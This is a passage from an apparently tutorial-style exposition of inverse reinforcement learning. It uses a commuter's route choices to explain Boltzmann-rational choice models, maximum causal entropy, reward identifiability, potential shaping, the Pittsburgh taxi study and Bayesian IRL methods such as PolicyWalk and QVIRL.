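In Rust's version, new shocks arrive at each decision. Suppose that routes B and C share their first turn and split later. At the first junction, the driver values that turn at the average, over the later shocks, of the value of whichever route turns out better. This is log(e⁻¹¹ + e⁻¹⁵) = −10.98, slightly above B's −11 because C will sometimes turn out better. Applying the formula at each junction and multiplying the probabilities along each route gives 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.5% as before, provided that the driver doesn't discount later rewards and the shocks average zero.

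Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) that Rust's estimation method and maximum causal entropy IRL, the 2010 extension of the entropy approach, are equivalent if the reward is a weighted sum of features. Economists and machine learning researchers had developed the two methods independently.

The two explanations give the same formula but can lead to opposite advice. A driver with Gumbel shocks never makes a mistake, so when this driver takes B, B is the best route that morning. Rawat and Rust point out that the entropy term in the objective then equals the expected value of the rewards that the observer can't see. With β = 1, the commuter's entropy is 0.61, so the hidden advantages of the chosen routes are worth an average of 0.61 minutes per trip. The extra driving averages only 0.29 minutes. An assistant that insisted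 on route A every day would therefore leave this driver about 0.32 minutes worse off per trip. But if the trips on B and C are mistakes, the same assistant would save the driver an average of 0.29 minutes per trip. The trip counts are identical in both cases, so the observer needs other evidence to decide between them.

The exact formula also depends on the shape of the shocks' distribution. In a choice between A and C alone, the driver would take C about 0.7% of the time with Gumbel shocks and 0.3% of the time with normally distributed shocks of the same standard deviation. In a choice between A and B, the driver would take B slightly more often with normal shocks than with Gumbel shocks.

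### Theory of behaviour or default forecast

These different arguments all lead to one formula, and each assumes an exponential or a logarithm. The worst-case guarantee uses a logarithmic penalty, Levine's tests have a pass probability of exp(r), and the Gumbel distribution has one exponential inside another. Their agreement is mathematically useful, but it isn't several independent pieces of evidence about people.

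Of these derivations, only the one with hidden shocks describes how a person chooses, and the description could easily be wrong. The derivation shows that people would choose in this way if their shocks were independent and followed a Gumbel distribution. But a craving for a particular bakery can last all week, and an accident on a shared bridge affects two routes at once, so shocks aren't always independent. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do choose in this way.

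Rawat and Rust also doubt that the entropy term can be a taste, because "it is not clear why individuals should care about the entropy" of their own policy. They find an alternative in Matejka and McKay (2015), where learning about the options takes effort or money. Entropy then measures the cost of information, and someone who gathers the best amount of it chooses according to the exponential formula. This fits the commuter example fairly well, since a driver who doesn't bother to check the traffic will sometimes take a slower road, which is a real mistake but a sensible one to risk. However, the result covers only a single choice. Rawat and Rust note that a version for sequences would have to track what the person believes after each step, and would be more complicated than the model most IRL methods use.

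The case for using the formula as a default is clearer. If a forecaster is scored by log loss, trusts the list of features and knows only their averages, no other forecast can guarantee a better score. But forecasters usually know more. Someone with the full record of 100 trips knows that the driver took the river road five times, and a forecast based only on average minutes doesn't use that information.

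The forecaster could add the river view as a second feature and match its average too. With three routes, the exponential model would then reproduce the record exactly, at 70%, 25% and 5%. With enough features, it can reproduce any set of positive probabilities over a finite list of routes. A close fit is therefore weak support for the exponential model as a theory of behaviour, unless the researchers chose the features before they looked at the trips.

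## What the frequency of mistakes reveals about rewards

If the commuter had taken route A on all 100 trips, the observer would learn that A is at least as good as B and C, but not how much better it is. The actual record includes 30 trips on B and C, and under the exponential model the observer can estimate how much worse those routes are from how often the commuter took them.

Taking logarithms of the ratio of two routes' probabilities gives

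β × (R(A) − R(B)) = ln(P(A) / P(B))

so the trip counts lead directly to estimates of the gaps:

| Comparison | Trips | Gap in return, in units of 1/β |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70 to 25 | ln(70/25) = 1.03 |
| A over C | 70 to 5 | ln(70/5) = 2.64 |

We can infer only β times each reward gap from the counts, but β cancels when we compare the gaps. C's reward is about 2.6 times as far below A's as B's is, although C's extra travel time is five times B's. If the driver dislikes every minute equally, something about route C must make up for about 2.4 of its five extra minutes, and the river view is an obvious candidate. We could not have inferred this from a hundred trips on A.

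*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) applies the same argument to teachers who say which of two options is better. A perfectly rational teacher always picks the better option, even if it is only slightly better. A less rational teacher sometimes picks the worse option when the two are close in value, so occasional mistakes show that the gap is small. The paper finds that asking the less rational teacher is often more informative, provided the learner knows each teacher's β.

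The sizes of the gaps matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a new route D turns out as good as A on half of all days and as bad as C on the other half. With the gaps in the table, D falls short of A by an average of 1.32 and B falls short by 1.03, so an assistant should recommend B. If C's gap were 1.5, D's average shortfall would be 0.75 and D would be the better choice, even though the driver would still rank A above B and B above C. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the general point that error-free comparisons reveal only rankings, while comparisons with exponential errors also reveal the sizes of the gaps.

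### Too few mistakes and too many

A driver who makes too few or too many mistakes reveals little about rewards. Suppose the driver chooses only between A and B, the true gap between them is one minute, and the observer knows β. The table shows roughly how precisely the observer could estimate the gap from 1,000 trips.

| β | Expected trips on B | Standard error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
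| 0 | 500 | No information |
| 0.1 | 475 | 38 seconds |
| 1 | 269 | 4.3 seconds |
| 2.4 | 83 | 2.9 seconds |
| 5 | 7 | 4.7 seconds |
| 10 | 0.05 | Usually no estimate |

A driver's choices reveal the most about the gap in travel time when the driver takes the worse route about one time in 12. At β = 10, about 96% of such records contain no trips on B. The observer can then say only that the gap is probably more than about 35 seconds, since a smaller gap would have produced some mistakes. At β = 100, the same record would rule out only gaps below about 3.5 seconds. As β grows without limit, the observer can learn only which route is better.

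Precision depends on β times the gap, so no driver is ideal for every comparison. A β of about 0.5 is best for measuring the five-minute gap between A and C. This is a reason to choose a teacher for each question, as Barnett and colleagues do.

Very noisy teachers are informative only when they give many answers. In an example from *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), a system that recommends papers has to estimate whether one kind of paper is worth 8 or 6. A professor with β = 50 would give practically the same answers in both cases. For a professor with β = 0.01, the frequency of each answer differs between the two cases, but only by about half a percentage point. Detecting that difference with any confidence would take around 40,000 answers.

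The commuter's 100 trips are a small sample too. An approximate 95% interval for the gap between A and B runs from 0.57 to 1.49, and for the gap between A and C from 1.73 to 3.55. The second interval is wider because the commuter took C only five times. With only 20 trips, there would be about a 36% chance of seeing no trip on C, and the formula would then give an infinite gap between A and C.

Better statistical methods cannot remove this problem. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) study a multi-armed bandit, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options and learns their average payoffs by trying them. An observer sees the choices but not the payoffs. They prove that no method of estimating an inferior option's average payoff from these choices can guarantee an average error that shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the expected number of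 times the chooser picks that option. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many bad choices.

Good learners make few mistakes. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) points out that standard learning algorithms pick an inferior option only about log T times in T rounds, so the lower bound on the error in estimating rewards from their choices shrinks as 1/√(log T). Going from a thousand rounds to a million reduces this bound by only 29%.

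### What a complete policy reveals

Drivers choose turns, so the observer of a real road network has a policy to work with. In the model that most of the theory uses, the probability of action a in state s is

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b))

where Q(s,a) is the *soft action value*. It is the immediate reward for the action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The value of a state is in turn V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b)), which allows for mistakes later on. Dividing the probabilities of two actions gives

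ln(π(a|s) / π(b|s)) = β × (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))

Suppose that B and C share a road from home to a fork. At home, the driver turns towards A on 70 trips and towards the fork on 30, so the gap between these two choices is ln(70/30) = 0.85. This is smaller than the gap of 1.03 between A and B because the driver can still choose C at the fork. The gap between B and C at the fork is ln(25/5) = 1.61.

These gaps measure how good each turn is, including everything it leads to. They do not show where along the way the reward arrives. *Potential shaping* is a change to the reward function that exploits this. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for the end of the task, and define

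R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. For the commuter, let the road to the fork take four minutes, set Φ to 3 at the fork and zero elsewhere, and ignore discounting:

| Stretch of road | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to fork | −4 | −1 |
| Fork to work by B | −7 | −10 |
| Fork to work by C | −11 | −14 |
| Whole of route B | −11 | −11 |
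| Whole of route C | −15 | −15 |

Each route keeps its return, so the two reward functions predict the same behaviour and no number of trips can tell them apart.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much freedom this leaves. If the observer knows β, the discount factor and where actions lead, every reward function that produces the policy π has the form

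R(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

where T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over s′. The function v can assign any values to the states, and each choice of v gives exactly one reward function.

They also tested this on an artificial problem with 10 states and 5 actions. The reward function has 50 entries, but the policy supplies only 40 independent probabilities, because the five in each state must add up to one. This leaves 10 of the reward's numbers undetermined. Starting from six random guesses, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. More data would not have helped, because the program already had the exact policy.

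When Cao and colleagues added the behaviour of a second agent with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95, their program recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. The second agent cares less about the future and so responds differently to late rewards, which makes it possible to separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues also prove that observing the same reward in two sufficiently different environments works, such as two road networks where the same turns lead to different places.

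An observer who sees only one policy can still use a rule to pick one reward from the family. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares for this and gives guarantees on the error when data are limited.

An optimal policy reveals much less about the reward than a noisy one. Skalse and colleagues characterise every reward function compatible with an optimal policy. The observer can again choose any value for each state. The best action must then achieve exactly that value, and every other action must fall short of it by any amount. In a problem with 10 states, 5 actions and one best action per state, a noisy policy would reveal the sizes of 40 gaps between the best action and the others, while an optimal policy shows only that each gap is greater than zero. For the commuter who always takes route A, route C could be one second worse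 or a thousand hours worse.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is harmless if an assistant only needs the best route on the existing roads, because, as Gleave and Toyer note, potential shaping never changes which policy is optimal. Even the ambiguity left by an optimal policy is harmless for this purpose.

Changes to the roads are more dangerous. Suppose the council diverts the road that led to the fork so that, after the same four minutes, it joins route A six minutes from work. Both ways to work now take ten minutes, and a driver who cares only about time would use them equally. But an observer who had settled on the shaped rewards, and attached them to turns, would still score the first turn at −1. With β = 1, that observer would predict that 95% of trips take the diverted road. This forecast is too high because it includes the three points added on the way to the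 fork but not the matching deduction at the fork, which the driver no longer passes. Recalculating the shaping for the new roads would fix this, but the observer doesn't know Φ.

Skalse and colleagues prove a stricter limit for rewards that can depend on where an action leads. The data then constrain only the average immediate reward of each action under the old conditions. If an action's possible results or their probabilities change, its average reward under the new conditions could be anything.

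The closed bridge on route A was an easier case because the observer assumed that only minutes mattered. No weight on minutes can add three points on the way to a fork and remove them afterwards, so this assumption rules out the shaped rewards. Much of a learned reward's ability to transfer therefore comes from the observer's list of features rather than from the trips.

### Biased people can reveal more than rational ones

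The mistakes discussed so far have been random slips. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked whether systematic biases can be informative too. They simulated people, because nobody can assign a bias to a real person or check an inferred reward against that person's true reward.

A rational planner can find the best policy by *value iteration*. It repeatedly updates the value of each state, using the reward of the best action plus the discounted value of what follows. Chan and colleagues altered one part of this calculation at a time:

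| Bias | What changes |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Better actions are more probable, but not certain |
| Illusion of control | The person misjudges how much depends on chance |
| Optimism or pessimism | The person overrates the chance of good or bad results |
| Prospect bias | Large gains and losses count for less than their full size, and losses can weigh more or less than gains |
| Extremal bias | The person cares about the best moment, not the total |
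| Myopic discounting | Later rewards count for too little |
| Short planning horizon | The person looks only a few steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The discount is steep for the near future and shallow for the far future |

Each bias had an adjustable strength. The first tests used 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the person's bias and its strength, watched 3, 15 or 30 steps, and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each reward function. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss on the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and an observer who learned nothing would score ln 64, or about 4.16.

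Given enough steps, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the observer learned more than it did from a rational person. With 30 steps, the observer learned most from an optimist, then from a person who overestimated the role of chance (one setting of the illusion-of-control bias), and then from a person with Boltzmann noise at β = 10. The differences were highly statistically significant, but a test with more than 800,000 degrees of freedom would detect almost any difference. The comparison also uses each bias at its best setting, and many other settings made inference worse, so the experiment doesn't show that biased behaviour is usually more informative.

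Biases help us infer a person's reward when they make behaviour depend more on it. In a small grid of ice and holes, a rational person always took the detour to a prize worth 4, whether a nearer prize was worth 1 or nothing. A person who looked only five steps ahead went for the nearer prize when it was worth 1, which showed that it had some value.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge between two others. The observer had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on keeping up speed. An observer who learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386.

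| Driver's planning horizon (steps) | Log loss | Similarity of learned and true weights | Return from using the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so the observer learned almost nothing. Short-sighted drivers who cared most about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road. The last two columns come from a separate learning method. A return of 1 would match the best possible trajectory. These two columns are weaker evidence because that test used a single true reward and the method started its search at the correct weights.

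Chan and colleagues also prove that the advantage can reach its theoretical maximum. Suppose one action has a reward θ, which is a whole number from 1 up to some limit, and the other has a reward of zero. A rational person always takes the first action, so their choices reveal nothing about θ. A person with Boltzmann noise takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. An observer who knows β and the exact policy can therefore identify θ.

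The theorem is correct, but it requires the exact policy, which is hard to obtain when θ is large. With β = 1, the person makes a mistake about twice in a billion choices if θ is 20, and a little under once in a billion if θ is 21. No one will observe a commuter for long enough to tell these rates apart.

### The error model must be right

All these inferences assume that the observer knows how mistakes depend on rewards. Under the earlier alternative to the exponential, 1/(1 + m)², where m is now the shortfall in return, the same 70, 25 and 5 trips would imply that C is about 4.1 times as far behind A as B is, instead of 2.6 times. If B's shortfall is worth one minute, the apparent value of the river view drops from 2.4 minutes to 0.9. The observer can't tell from the trips which formula is right without already knowing something about the driver's rewards.

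Some mistakes don't show how much worse one option is than another. A new commuter might try each of the three routes ten times, find that A is fastest and take it for the next 70 trips. From the totals of 80, 10 and 10, the log-odds formula would put B and C equally far behind A, at ln 8 = 2.08, although C is four minutes slower than B. Guo and colleagues use a strategy of this kind, which explores at random for a fixed period and then commits, to show that no method can estimate rewards from every competent learner. To make estimation possible, the amount a learner explores has to depend on the differences in reward.

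Skalse and colleagues similarly warn that their own results for noisy comparisons "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise". They add that real demonstrations are rarely optimal or exactly Boltzmann-rational.

Chan and colleagues tested how a wrong model of the person affects reward inference by giving the observer a Boltzmann model with β = 10 while the simulated person had some other bias. The harm to inference was much greater than the differences between biases when the observer had the correct model. In some cases the observer did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior, because the wrong model made it confident in the wrong reward.

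In the grid of ice and holes, for example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small prize nearby because the larger one is farther away than that. An observer who assumes that the person's mistakes are random concludes that the nearby prize must be worth nearly as much as the distant one. Each further trip to the small prize makes the observer more certain of this.

A roughly correct model of a person's bias was often enough to avoid the worst errors in the inferred reward. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. So did an observer who mistook a short planning horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse. But Chan and colleagues say that benefiting from a person's irrationality still requires a precise model of it.

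## Fitting a reward to demonstrations

The exponential model turns a reward function into a forecast of behaviour. To fit a reward, the observer works backwards and adjusts the reward until the forecast agrees with the recorded trips. For the commuter, fix β at 1 and let each minute cost w points. A route's return is then −w times its minutes, and w is the only unknown. (Fixing β loses nothing here, because the trip counts reveal only the product of β and w.)

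Under the model, the logarithm of the probability of one trip is

log P(τ) = θ·f(τ) − log Z(θ)

where θ·f(τ) is the weighted sum of the trip's feature counts. Raising the return of the route that the driver took increases the first term. But raising the return of any route, taken or not, also increases log Z, which counts against the fit. The derivative of log Z with respect to the weights is

(1/Z) Σ f(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) = Σ P(τ) f(τ)

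and this is the average feature count that the model predicts. The slope of the average log-likelihood is therefore the observed feature counts minus the expected ones, as Ziebart and colleagues showed in 2008. If the driver's trips contain more of a feature than the model expects, its weight should go up, and if they contain less, it should go down.

The commuter's trips average 10.50 minutes. At w = 1, the model expects 10.29. The driver spends longer on the road than the model predicts, so a minute must cost less than one point. The observer can lower w by the size of the gap and repeat:

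| Step | Cost per minute (w) | Expected minutes | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 10.29 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 10.37 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 10.45 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 10.49 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 10.50 | Under 0.01 |

The two averages agree at w = 0.60, and the adjustments stop. The 100 trips are about 135 times as probable at this weight as at w = 1.

This balance is possible because the model gives the worse routes some probability. At w = 1, route B adds 0.27 minutes to the expected time and route C adds 0.02. At w = 0.60, they add 0.34 and 0.16, which together make up the driver's extra half-minute. If the model allowed only the best route, the expected time would be exactly 10 minutes at every positive w, so adjusting w could not account for the extra half-minute.

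The log-likelihood has only one peak, because its slope always falls as a weight rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the feature under the model. The search can therefore start anywhere. The same variance, which is 0.87 at the peak, gives w a standard error of about 0.11 after 100 trips and an approximate 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.81.

The fitted model is the maximum entropy forecast from earlier. It predicts 34 trips on B and 3 on C, but the driver made 25 and 5. If the model were true, a mismatch this large would occur only about three times in 100. Either the driver cares about something besides minutes, or the errors don't quite follow the exponential formula.

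When there are many features, some of their observed averages will be unreliable. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for this uncertainty amounts to penalising large weights, with a heavier penalty where the average is less certain. The return doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Gleave and Toyer explain that the likelihood argument works for any reward function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. The maximum entropy justification no longer applies when the return isn't a weighted sum, but they say the method still appears to work well.

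*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same update to fraud at the payments company Ant International. The features include payment amounts, waiting times and combinations such as switching cards on the same device after a rejection. Every weight starts at zero. The program generates payment sequences, raises the weight of any feature that is rarer in them than in real fraud, retrains its policy on the new reward and repeats. It estimates the expected feature counts from samples because there are too many possible payments to list. The researchers then add the generated sequences to the training data for fraud detectors, and report that this helps more than adding sequences from rival generators. This is evidence that the sequences are realistic enough to be useful, but weaker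 evidence that the weights describe what fraudsters want.

### Backward and forward passes

The second term of the slope is a sum over every possible route. Ziebart and colleagues calculate it without listing the routes, by sweeping through the map twice. On the road map used earlier, B and C share a four-minute road to a fork and then take another 7 and 11 minutes. With w = 1, the backward pass starts from work:

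1. Give the destination a Z of 1.
2. At the fork, multiply the exponential of each road's reward by the Z at its far end. This gives e⁻⁷ × 1 = 0.000912 for B and e⁻¹¹ × 1 = 0.0000167 for C.
3. Add these to get the fork's own Z, 0.000929.
4. Do the same at home. Route A gives e⁻¹⁰ = 0.0000454 and the road to the fork gives e⁻⁴ × 0.000929 = 0.0000170, so home has a Z of 0.0000624.
5. Divide each road's number by the Z of the place where the road begins. At home, the driver chooses A with probability 72.7% and the fork with probability 27.3%. At the fork, the driver chooses B with probability 98.2% and C with probability 1.8%.

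The forward pass starts from home:

1. Give home a probability of 1.
2. Multiply by the choice probabilities to find how often the driver uses each road. The driver reaches the fork on 27.3% of trips, then uses B's last stretch on 26.8% and C's on 0.5%.
3. Multiply each road's minutes by its probability and add them up: 0.727 × 10 + 0.273 × 4 + 0.268 × 7 + 0.005 × 11 = 10.29.

Home's Z equals e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹¹ + e⁻¹⁵, the sum over the three complete routes. With only three routes, the algorithm takes no less work than adding them directly, but its advantage grows quickly with the number of forks. A journey through 20 forks in a row, each with two branches that rejoin, has over a million possible routes but only 40 branches, and each pass handles each branch once. On a map with loops, a trip could go on forever, so the algorithm runs for a large fixed number of steps, which makes the result slightly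 approximate.

### When actions have uncertain results

The backward pass needs a rule for actions that can lead to more than one place. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied a trajectory's exponentiated return by the probabilities of its chance events. They presented this as an approximation for problems where chance has a limited effect on behaviour. An action's Z is then the exponential of its immediate reward times the average Z of the places it may lead to. Writing V for log Z, the action's value is

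Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

where E is the average over the possible next states s′. Levine gets the same formula from exact inference in his model, which asks how probable each action is given that every step turns out to be optimal.

The formula strongly favours gambles. Take an action with a 1% chance of +10 and a 99% chance of −10. Its expected value is −9.8, but its score is

log(0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99 × e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 5.4

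because e¹⁰ is about 22,000 and swamps everything else. In a choice between this gamble and a safe action worth zero, the model would gamble 99.5% of the time. Levine traces the problem to the conditioning. Anyone who learns that an attempt succeeded should conclude that the person was lucky as well as that the person chose well. Given success, the gamble's good outcome has a probability of 99.99998%, so the calculation proceeds as if the person could arrange to win.

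The mistake carries over into the inferred reward. Suppose the commuter, who never takes the drawbridge, has it as a fourth route. It takes 5 minutes on the one day in ten when the bridge is down and 25 minutes otherwise, for an average of 23, and the commuter can't check in advance. At w = 1, the formula would predict the drawbridge for 92% of trips. Fitting w to the usual 100 trips with this formula would lower it to 0.23, because a smaller w reduces the drawbridge's predicted share. This fitted w is well under half the penalty per minute that the trips would otherwise imply, and the model would still predict the drawbridge for 14% of trips.

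In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues corrected this with the principle of *maximum causal entropy*. It measures the uncertainty of each action given only what the person knows when choosing it, and takes the probabilities of chance events as fixed. The best policy then maximises the expected return plus the sum of these action entropies. Suppose we already know V for every possible next state. In the current state, the policy must maximise

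Σ π(a|s) × (r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] − log π(a|s))

over the action probabilities. A Lagrange multiplier keeps the probabilities adding up to one, and setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] − constant

This is the exponential rule for soft action values again, with β = 1. The constant is V(s), the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s,a) over all actions, and the value of an action is

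Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

The policy can choose the action but not its outcome, so the model again scores each action by the ordinary expectation over its outcomes. The gamble now scores −9.8, and the model picks it over the safe action about once in 18,000 choices. With this rule, the drawbridge hardly affects the fit, and w stays at about 0.60.

Levine reaches the same equations by not letting the inference change the probabilities of chance events. Gleave and Toyer give another reason to leave chance out of the entropy. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the chance events, so maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results. For example, the drawbridge would earn a bonus of 0.33 just because nobody knows whether it will be up.

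The backward pass now averages the logarithm of Z over the possible next states instead of Z itself, while the forward pass and the slope stay the same. If each action has only one possible result, the old and new methods agree. Replacing the logarithm of the sum of exponentials with a maximum turns the backward pass into value iteration.

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum causal entropy on a simulated helicopter. They took a controller that was optimal for hovering, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. They learned a cost function from these imperfect flights, computed the best controller for it, and scored that controller on the original cost function. Maximum margin planning did badly, because no cost function has an optimal flight that matches the demonstrated features. The maximum causal entropy controller always did at least as well as the demonstrations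 and often better. The test suited this method, because the errors were random noise of roughly the kind that the model assumes.

### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues developed the 2008 method for a real road network, where each turn always leads to the same road, so the difficulty with chance doesn't arise. Their map of Pittsburgh and its surroundings had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. The GPS recordings of the 25 taxi drivers covered 12 weeks and over 3,000 hours of driving.

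After cleaning the data, they trained on 20% of the trips and tested on the remaining 7,403. They learned a single set of weights for all drivers and destinations. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and end. They compared their model with a fastest-route planner, with maximum margin planning and, as the strictest test, with a model that applies the exponential separately to the choice at each junction.

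| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log probability of a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | None |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | None |
| Exponential at each junction, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Exponential at each junction, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | None |
| Exponential over whole routes | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

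The whole-route model was best on all three measures, with differences statistically significant at the 1% level. It got 6.4 percentage points more of the distance right than the fastest route did, but only about one point more than its closest rival. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning a reward with some allowance for error. The way the model spread probability over routes mattered less for picking the single best route than for the probabilities themselves, since a typical trip was nearly three times as probable under the whole-route model. Even this model got at least 90% of the distance right on only about half the trips.

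Ziebart and colleagues made the learned weights easy to interpret by converting them to seconds, with interstate driving fixed at 65 miles per hour, or about 55 seconds per mile. The drivers behaved as if each additional road segment added 1.4 seconds beyond the time attributed to its length and type, which penalizes routes made up of many short roads.

The study fitted the weights within its class of "reasonably good paths", so the second term of the slope includes only mildly worse alternatives. The choice of class can affect the fitted weights. If the commuter's observer left route C out of the class and dropped the five trips on it, the fitted cost per minute would rise from 0.60 to 1.03. If the observer left C out but kept its trips in the observed average, the cost would fall to zero, because A and B can match that average of 10.50 minutes only with an even split.

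### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Maximum likelihood returns a single best reward, even when several others fit nearly as well. Ramachandran and Amir proposed *Bayesian IRL* in 2007 to keep track of all of them. The observer starts with a *prior*, which gives each reward function a probability before any demonstrations, and uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a *posterior*:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × P(demonstrations | R)

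For the likelihood, they use an exponential rule applied to each action separately. If the commuter's three routes all split at a single junction, this gives the same probabilities as the model above. Suppose the observer considers four possible costs per minute equally probable at first, and the trips arrive in steady proportions:

| Cost per minute | Prior | After 20 trips | After 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
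| 0 | 25% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 58.7% | 98.9% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 22.0% | 0.7% |

The best single estimate is 0.6 after 20 trips and also after 100. But 0.3 and 1.0 are still plausible after 20 trips, and only the posterior shows this.

The prior can express what the observer knows about a task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest one that favours rewards near zero if most states don't matter, and one that favours extreme values if only a few states are goals. For a dungeon adventure game, they used a prior that links the rewards of similar situations, since it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure. They also show that Ng and Russell's original algorithm is a special case that returns the most probable reward under a prior favouring values near zero, provided the expert is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy.

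An assistant with a posterior over reward functions can average them, weighted by their probability, and plan once for the average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this policy has the lowest expected loss, because a fixed policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards. However, this method doesn't limit how badly the policy could do under less probable reward functions.

Calculating the average exactly is usually impossible, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, estimates it by a random walk through reward functions:

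1. Start from a random reward function and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a small change to the reward of one state.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal. If not, repair it, which usually takes only a few steps.
4. Move to the new reward function if it is more probable. If it is less probable, move there with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Repeat many times and average the reward functions visited.

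The walk can be run without the overall constant that makes the posterior add up to one, because that constant cancels in the ratio. The denominator in each action's probability doesn't cancel, because it changes with the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir drop it when they prove that the walk converges quickly, but without it, a reward function that was higher everywhere would look more probable just for being higher.

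Ramachandran and Amir compared PolicyWalk with Ng and Russell's algorithm on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They used two simulated experts, one that had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy and one that planned slightly too few steps ahead. PolicyWalk's estimates were substantially closer to the true reward and produced better policies. Neither expert followed the exponential rule that PolicyWalk assumes, so the method can tolerate some mismatch, although both experts were close to optimal.

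### A current form of Bayesian IRL

Bayesian IRL was slow to spread because the walk has to keep solving planning problems, one for each change of policy. As recently as 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote that it had worked only in relatively simple environments. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of this work by starting from the value of each action. Finding the optimal values for a given reward takes a long calculation, but the reverse takes one step:

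R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γE[max Q*(s′,a′)]

Here Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the next actions a′.

Their method, QVIRL, also replaces the random walk with *variational inference*, which picks the closest match to the posterior from a convenient family of distributions. A neural network outputs a mean and standard deviation for each action's value, along with its correlations with the values of other actions. Training makes the demonstrated actions probable while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior. The method needs approximations because the maximum of several normally distributed values is not normally distributed.

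Bajgar and colleagues first tested whether the resulting uncertainty was accurate. They generated 100 random grids of 64 squares, each with five demonstrations of five steps. They compared QVIRL with ValueWalk, a slower sampler whose results they treated as correct, and with AVRIL, a variational method from 2021. Policy scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for optimal.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Score of the learned policy |
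|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

QVIRL's intervals were about as wide as they should be, while AVRIL's were much too narrow. But the demonstrators in these grids were programs whose errors followed the exponential formula with β = 2, the same kind of error the method assumes. We therefore can't infer from the 90% figure how often such an interval would contain a real commuter's reward.

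They also used the posterior to plan cautiously, choosing the policy with the best average return over the worst tenth of plausible rewards. For QVIRL, this lowered the true score from 70.8 to 66.9 and raised the worst-tenth average only from 49.0 to 49.7. That average rose slightly more for ValueWalk, which suggests that QVIRL describes the extremes of the posterior less well than its centre. The truly optimal policy scored −4.1 on the same measure because it crosses squares where an observer has little idea of the reward, as the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares.

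QVIRL learned two Atari video games directly from the screen image, using 20 demonstrations by a trained program. In Pong it averaged 19.7 points, compared with 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that keeps no distribution over rewards. In Space Invaders it averaged 701, compared with 740. QVIRL predicted the program's moves in games it hadn't seen much better than IQ-Learn did, with an average log-likelihood of −2.1 against −12.4 in Pong and −5.2 against −9.0 in Space Invaders.

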